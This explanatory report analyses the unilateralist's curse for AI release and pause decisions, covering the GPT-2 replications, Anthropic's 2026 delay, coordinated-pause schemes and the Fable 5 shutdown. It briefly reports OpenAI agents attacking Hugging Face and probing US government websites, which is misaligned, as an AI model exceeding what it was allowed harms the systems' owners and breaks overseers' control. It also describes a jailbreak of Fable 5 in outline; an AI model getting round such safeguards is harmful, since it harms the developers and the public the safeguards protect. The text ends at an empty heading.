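GPT-2 fits the unilateralist's curse only loosely. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists shared goals and independent decisions among the conditions for the curse. The groups that copied GPT-2 read one another's posts, so their decisions were not fully independent, and publishing a model brought attention to whoever did it, so their goals may have differed. It is also unclear whether releasing GPT-2 did more harm than good. If it did more good, letting any one developer release it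 led to the right decision sooner than OpenAI reached it.

### What people do when anyone can act

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people that tested whether people allow for the unilateralist's curse. Some experiments gave scenarios to participants such as elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. In others, members of the public played games for money. Group members shared a goal but had different information, and any one of them could force the outcome on the rest.

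People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made some hold back. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

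In one of the games, one of two boxes held a prize. The group opened box A unless at least one member chose box B. Each member got a private clue about where the prize was, with a stated 51% to 100% chance of being right. A member who wants the group to win should require a stronger clue before choosing B when more people can choose it.

In *Unilateralist*, Baldava simulated this game in 2025 using formulas fitted to data from Lewis and colleagues. In groups of three playing for one cent, the average person's estimated threshold for opening box B is about 76% confidence, close to the ideal of 75%. In groups of fifty, the ideal rises to about 97%, but the estimated threshold rises only to 77%. If all fifty people used that threshold, then when the prize was in box A, the group would wrongly open box B 94% of the time, compared with 6% at the ideal threshold. So people hardly adjusted their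 caution to the number of others who could act. Real groups would include some people with much lower thresholds, which would make the problem worse.

### Talking, deferring and demanding more

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should do so less readily, by just enough to stop the group from acting too often. They suggest several ways to follow it.

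The most obvious safeguard is for developers to talk to each other before releasing, as Leahy did. But they may not know who else has built the same system, or may be unwilling to discuss it. OpenAI found these conversations difficult in 2019 because they concerned companies' private systems and it was unclear whom to approach. Describing a dangerous discovery to others can also spread it.

Developers could also obey a decision they disagree with while continuing to argue against it. If they hold a majority vote and obey the result, the chance of releasing the harmful system falls to 3%. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would lower it to 16%. Developers can also defer to existing laws and customs, but when countries have different laws, the most permissive country may decide for everyone.

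Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. If only those able to release a system vote, the result may lean towards release, because people who thought the system too dangerous never built it. A vote among the groups that had copied GPT-2 would have left out everyone who chose not to. But a developer who intends to ignore the result arguably shouldn't have a vote.

If developers can't communicate, each can set a higher threshold for release, just as a sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best thresholds for systems whose true values average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. With two developers, each should release only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four the threshold is 1, and with five it is about 1.1. Five developers using that threshold would release the harmful system 9% of the time instead of 58%, and would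 still release the beneficial one 95% of the time. But if one of the five ignores the threshold and releases at any estimate above zero, the chance that the harmful system is released rises to 22%.

### When the dissenter is right

Many people we now admire ignored what most of their peers thought. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds others, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including the threat of losing funding or going to prison, and that a principle of conformity would add to that pressure.

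Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favor their principle, though they suspect we remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. In an earlier version of the paper (*The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), they also accept that if the curse has been offsetting too much deference to authority, removing only the curse could make things worse.

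Some of these examples don't fit the model because the people involved did not share a goal. Ellsberg's colleagues were part of the government he exposed, and the public might well have voted for the leak. Semmelweis's handwashing was also easy to reverse, since doctors could have stopped if it hadn't worked. The objection is strong when someone wants to publish a warning or test an idea, but much weaker when the action could do serious, irreversible harm.

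The dissenter is also not always obvious. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes open sharing as routine and expected in their field. By that standard, OpenAI was the dissenter in 2019 and the Brown students were following custom, so deferring to custom would have favored release.

Another objection is that the curse as described applies only to naive actors, because rational ones already adjust for it. A developer's choice to release matters only if no one else releases, and in that case everyone else has probably judged the system harmful. So she should give less weight to her own favorable estimate, much as a juror with a veto has reason to doubt her own judgment. Bostrom and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that people can do the calculation, and the results for large groups in the box game support that doubt.

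Even perfect reasoning would not remove the problem. Suppose that harmful and beneficial systems are equally common, that both errors are equally bad, and that each of five developers can tell only whether a system looks good or bad, and is right 84% of the time. If they can't talk and all follow the same rule, the best rule is for each to release a system that looks good with a probability of 46%. Together they will then release 32% of harmful systems and withhold 8% of beneficial ones. On average this is worse than leaving the decision to one developer, who makes each error 16% of the time, and far worse than a majority vote, which makes each error 3% of the time.

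Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if rivals have doubts, because later trials will check for side effects. He thinks the curse matters more for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He thought future AI would involve all three, though the AI of 2016 did not.

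### Open-weight models in 2026

By late 2026, several developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, publish capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. The only company with a dangerous ability can keep it from the public until others catch up. After that, the most optimistic developer determines whether it is released, and nobody can recall the copies once it is.

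As training gets cheaper, more people can release a model. The Brown replication used about $50,000 of computing in 2019. By 2024, according to Willison, someone could train the smallest version of a GPT-2-class model for around $20. People who aren't developers can also release a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers before publishing the model, but someone leaked it after 12 days.

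Developers in 2026 also compete for customers and prestige, and Bostrom and colleagues leave this competition out of their model. If it raises every developer's estimate by half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of five releases the harmful system rises from 58% to 84%. Under majority rule, the chance of release rises from 3% to 17%, because voting doesn't cancel a bias that all the voters share.

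Withholding a model can still be worthwhile if someone uses the time to prepare. A developer whose model is good at finding security flaws can give maintainers of important software a few months to fix them, so that the same ability does less harm when an open-weight model has it too. But the developer cannot extend the delay without the consent of its competitors, some of them in other countries, and any one of them can then break the agreement.

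## The 2026 pauses: when stopping needs several developers to agree

An industry-wide pause fails if any one developer keeps going, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, as happens when any one developer can release a system like GPT-2. A pause is harder to sustain the more developers it involves and the longer it lasts. Suppose five developers all stop training, and each has an independent 2% chance of dropping out each week. The chance that all five are still pausing after six weeks is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. After six months it is 7%.

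By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their own training, their leaders had called for a wider slowdown, and some of their customers had sued them over it. There had been no pause agreed among several developers.

### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and better alignment, so that the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei writes only that "we" decided, and describes the company's measures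 as voluntary and unilateral, so this was centralized control.

Smaller-scale research continued, and customers kept the models they had. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

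OpenAI had already stopped training twice that year, in July after its agents attacked Hugging Face and in September after agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the September pause began within hours of the company disclosing the problem. A company that needs nobody's consent can stop that quickly, but it can also start again whenever it likes. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

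### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because the delay holds up one training run while research and development continue.

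A rough calculation, much simpler than the forecasters' model, gives a similar figure. If the new model would have made Anthropic's research 6% faster, the company would lose 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days, by going six weeks without it. The company can also use what it learns in those weeks to improve the January run.

Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if a company did this with every such model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Because the wait recurs with each new model, 14 days can matter more than six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would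 delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results. They point out that in September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, far more than these measures would provide. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now says that Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

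All these estimates depend on how fast AI will accelerate its own development, which is very uncertain. They also consider only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If six weeks of security work stopped someone from stealing the next model, the delay would be worth a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

### What a lone pause can achieve

Better security and alignment for Anthropic's own models do not require anyone else to pause. Slowing the whole field does. Even if a company stopped all its research, and its rivals carried on at their usual speed, then:

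delay to the frontier = the pause or the company's lead over the fastest developer still working, whichever is shorter

If a company with a three-month lead pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by only three, because its closest rival has caught up by then. A pause by a company in second place doesn't delay the frontier at all. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So a pause by one US company could delay the frontier by a few months at most, while a pause by all of them could delay it by perhaps 6 to 12 months.

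China might also slow down if the US did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. If this slowed Chinese progress by a quarter, closing a six-month gap would take eight months.

A lone pause might also set an example, which is part of what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more capable models, which encourages its rivals to do the same. A rival could copy the 14-day wait or use the six weeks to catch up. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

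### Why developers might agree and still not pause

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. According to the statement, each company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". This pressure can keep developers from pausing even if all of them would like to.

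Suppose each of five developers gains 10 units if all of them pause, loses 5 if it pauses while another continues, and gets 0 if it doesn't join. A developer should then join only if it thinks the chance that all four others will join is above one third. If it expects each of them to join independently with 70% probability, that chance is 24%, so it should refuse. At 80%, the chance is 41%, so it should join. The same five companies could therefore end up pausing or racing depending on what they expect of one another, and talking might shift those expectations enough to change the outcome.

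Talking is not enough if a developer can do better by cheating. If it could gain 15 units by continuing while the other four pause, it would leave the pause even if it were certain the others would stay. Preventing this would require a penalty of more than 5 units, which developers cannot easily impose on each other.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, can make it risky for developers even to discuss a joint pause. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and warned that some of this would need government support. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

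Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint, quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, objects to "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability". The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but that kind of pause does the least to slow the frontier.

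The court will have to decide whether four executives made an agreement when they endorsed an idea in public. Their endorsement was a very weak way to pause AI because it set no date, no limit and no penalty for carrying on.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, but that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving people confidence in their safety. Both could be right, since a company can improve its safeguards on its own, while a joint limit on training is legally riskier.

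In November, a business group asked a panel of antitrust experts about a special exemption, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) summarizes their anonymous answers. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. Professional engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work was dangerous, and the Court rejected that argument.

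The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room under antitrust law for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Some senators nevertheless tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Others doubt the companies' motives. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration used that term for the companies' request for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a "ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a freeze protects whoever is ahead. Agreement among the leading companies is therefore weaker evidence that a pause is needed than the same view from people with nothing to gain. It is still some evidence,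 since a pause also costs the leaders sales.

A law could avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same rule do not have to agree with each other. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Congress let a federal AI center decide when a pause is warranted. This would give the government centralized control, at least within the United States, in place of a pause that any company can break. But President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

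### A pause triggered by a failed test

Developers who want to pause together also have to agree on when to do so. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. They study the dangerous capability, add precautions, and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

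Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, they commit to pausing through an agreement with each other. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and pause whenever any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause.

Much depends on who decides that a model has failed. A developer that tests its own model has a reason to pass it, especially if a failure would also stop its partners. A developer that has fallen behind is tempted to report a failure, because that would halt the leaders. An auditor avoids both problems, but everyone then depends on one auditor's judgment.

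Suppose five developers each test their newest model for the same dangerous capability. If all five models have it, each test detects it 60% of the time, and if none has it, each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The results are independent. The table compares one auditor's test with different quorums for a shared pause.

| What triggers a shared pause | Pause when the capability is present | Pause when it is absent |
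|---|---|---|
| One auditor's single test | 60% | 5% |
| A failure at any one of five developers | 99% | 23% |
| Failures at two or more | 91% | 2% |
| Failures at three or more | 68% | 0.1% |

If one failed test is enough to pause everyone, the rule catches nearly every real danger but stops the whole industry in almost a quarter of harmless cases. Requiring a second failure catches more real dangers than the single auditor does and stops fewer harmless cases. However, if only one developer has the dangerous model, this rule would usually miss it because the other four have nothing to find. One failure could instead trigger a two-week pause while other developers or an auditor test the same model. If all five developers use the same flawed test, their combined results are no more reliable than one auditor's.

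A shared pause also has to start quickly. METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic's research pace, and a dispute that long over a failed test would outlast Anthropic's six-week delay. The developers would therefore have to agree on the tests and thresholds before anyone knows whose model will fail first.

If one developer refuses to pause, the others can keep pausing only until it catches up, unless they are willing to fall behind. A refusal by a small company two years behind hardly matters, but a refusal by the leader makes the pause nearly useless. The others can only complain if the pause is voluntary, whereas if the law requires it, the government can punish a developer that refuses, as long as it has power over that developer.

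Some newer proposals try to avoid the argument about who failed. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a powerful model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The auditor could allow one version to be used early in an emergency, such as to counter a model already causing damage. The wait can start immediately because nobody has to find a danger first, but it delays safe models as long as dangerous ones.

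OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models that predict text better than a set level until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other measures. Developers could game the number, and Pachocki acknowledges it is hard to compare between companies and does not cover advances made after pretraining. Developers would not have to judge each model under such a limit, but somebody would still have to choose the level.

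### When everyone makes the same mistake

Coordination can prevent the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone, but it can also lead every developer to make the same mistake. In the earlier example with five developers, following one shared judgment cuts the chance of releasing a harmful system from 58% to 16%, but raises the chance of withholding a beneficial one from almost zero to 16%.

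If harmful and beneficial systems are equally common, the shared judgment has the lower expected loss unless a wrongful pause is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful release. If only one system in ten is harmful, the shared judgment is better only when a wrongful release is at least 3.4 times as bad as a wrongful pause. Many people who fear AI catastrophes would put that ratio far higher. For a system whose worst effect is bad customer service, letting developers decide separately is probably better.

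A majority vote would do better still, as long as the developers do not share all their tests and assumptions. So they might agree to follow a common decision while keeping their safety research separate.

Separate research also has a drawback. Suppose each of five developers uses its own method for controlling its AI, and each method has an independent 10% chance of failing. There is a 41% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all five do. If all five use the same method, and it fails for everyone or for no one, there is a 10% chance that every developer loses control of its AI and a 90% chance that none does. Separate methods are better if the remaining systems can contain one that goes wrong. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against carelessly built AI. The common method is safer if a single failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

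### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). It also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, presumably in the methods that protect private messages, payments and other data.

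The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but announced no pause. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Anyone with a good enough model or enough mathematical skill might find the same weaknesses, so an agreement between two companies may not be enough, even though it looks much easier to reach than an industry-wide one. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes this objection in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants researchers to disclose their findings carefully but not to slow down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.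 If ten other groups each had an independent 5% chance of finding a given weakness within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 40%.

A pause on this research would also delay the defense. Pausing the training of a dangerous model means losing its benefits, but if researchers stop looking for weaknesses in encryption, those weaknesses remain for others to find. The case for secrecy is stronger once researchers have found a weakness, because publishing it before people can replace the vulnerable encryption would help attackers. The companies' reply fits this distinction between searching and publishing, since they restricted what they had found but didn't promise to stop looking. The NSA might weigh searching and publishing differently, because part of its job is to break other countries' codes.

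## Who controlled access to the strongest US models in 2026: company, then government

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to partners it had selected, because it thought the model too dangerous for the public. In June it released a similarly capable model to everyone, and three days later the US government forced it to switch that model off.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

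Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to attack a system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, ranks such models above all but the most skilled people at this work. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

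Defenders can use this ability to fix flaws, but attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, June 2026). It therefore gave access in stages, so that defenders could repair important software before attackers got the same help. Its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

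Anthropic talked to US officials about the model and consulted security agencies about the 40 additional organizations (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). But nobody had settled whether Anthropic needed the government's consent. In late April, the White House opposed giving about 70 more companies access, citing security and a lack of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

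The government later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the AI company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post reported that the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the June release.

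### What defenders did with the head start

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious.

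Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

Outsiders also had trouble checking what the program achieved. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing a flaw before it is patched helps attackers. Months later, though, the security firm VulnCheck found that the entries in Anthropic's public ledger still did not add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed.

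### A model of early access

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, ask when giving defenders a new model first is better than releasing it to everyone or to no one. In their game, a developer chooses how many weeks defenders have the model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then race to deal with the same software flaws.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the defender's patch. Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, which is higher with a better model. For one side working on a single flaw:

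average weeks needed = sum of 1/(weekly chance of success) over the steps

This formula gives the times below when we use the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 as the old model and Mythos Preview as the new one. The times don't account for attackers who work from the patch.

| Who has the new model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
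| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Everyone | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving everyone the new model speeds up both attackers and defenders but increases the attackers' lead from about one and a half weeks to three, while giving it only to defenders puts them ahead. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from being more capable than attackers, and hardly at all from better models that both sides share.

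For two flaws, the best head start in their model is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The researchers also randomly varied their estimates of the AI models' abilities for four successive releases and a single flaw. Some head start was best in 80 to 95% of these trials, depending on the release. For Mythos Preview, it was best in 95% of trials, but the median head start was only 12 weeks.

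Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly chances of success by showing benchmark results to five "experts", including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all played by one language model, GPT-5.1. Five personas of one model are likely to make correlated errors, so the differences between their answers probably understate the real uncertainty. The 80 to 95% range is based on these estimates, so it probably understates the uncertainty too.

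The researchers also had no data on what delay costs a developer, so they chose a value for which a limited head start was best in a test case. If the cost were high enough, immediate release would be best. Their model leaves out competing developers, even though a rival could end the head start early by publishing an equally capable AI model. The paper is therefore better support for giving defenders some head start than for any particular number of weeks.

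Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. This was less than either 12 or 24 weeks, but Claude Fable 5 had safeguards against helping attackers, which Landolt and colleagues do not model. Defenders still had their head start only if attackers could not bypass those safeguards.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

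A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly Anthropic's position changed. By Anthropic's account, it had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

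Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with the White House meant for another topic. The White House suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

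The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Officials say they had already spent hours that day asking it to withdraw Fable 5. Politico's reporting, summarized in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, describes about 24 hours of discussions.

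At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws on technology that foreign intelligence services could use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

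Semafor reported another reason besides the jailbreak itself: the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used it. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

### How the models came back

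Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press reports cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible with current technology.

On 26 June, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. They included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

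Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's commitments as a reason.

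### Who assessed the risk

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that no interagency review took place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they do not have to sign off on "is-informed" letters like the one Lutnick sent, which privately notify a company that it needs a license.

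Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models. The government published no such assessment with the order, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had tried Amazon's technique on other models before Lutnick signed.

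Officials at the White House and the Treasury also took part, but control was still centralized because Lutnick needed nobody else's consent. If the officials all relied on the Amazon report, their agreement added little evidence beyond it. The other companies' calls would be further evidence only if those companies had done their own tests, and no one has said whether they had.

### Whether the order was a mistake

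David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic had also called such models too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some critics thought the company had brought the order on itself. The quick discovery of one bypass was also a reason to worry that somebody would find a worse one.

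Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attacks, and that other public models had the same abilities. It later reported that several weaker models could find all the flaws in Amazon's report. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write one working exploit, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that if every jailbreak this small justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

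Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She said that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask and that the model had answered as intended. But Anthropic had shown her the report, and most of the public technical evidence also comes from Anthropic, including the statement that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

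The jailbreak was also a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. Doubt about some of those partners was a better reason, but officials could have just removed them from the list. Cutting off every foreign national also took the model away from defenders.

The order could also have been right on the first day and wrong a few days later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 provides 1 unit of benefit a day and that a serious jailbreak would do 20 units of harm a day. Suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance of a serious jailbreak is above 5%. If the chance based on Amazon's report was 10%, each day of suspension would prevent a net loss of 1 unit on average.

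Now suppose that after three days, independent testers find that weaker models can do everything the report describes, and that this result is ten times as likely if the jailbreak is minor as if it is serious. The chance of a serious jailbreak falls to about 1%, and each further day of suspension loses about 0.8 units. The order would have gained 3 units in the first three days and lost about 12 over the next fifteen, judged by the evidence available each day.

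On the public evidence, a brief suspension of Fable 5 is easier to defend than a shutdown of both models that lasted more than two weeks. Evidence that the government has kept secret could change this judgment. If a hostile group was using the jailbreak for serious attacks, the order may have prevented a lot of harm.

The end of the order doesn't show whether it was a mistake either. The government might have lifted it because Anthropic fixed a real danger, or because officials realized they had overreacted and the new classifier gave them a reason to stop. If a mistaken order had a 70% chance of ending within three weeks and a justified one had a 60% chance, the reversal would raise the probability of a mistake only from 50% to 54%.

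### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

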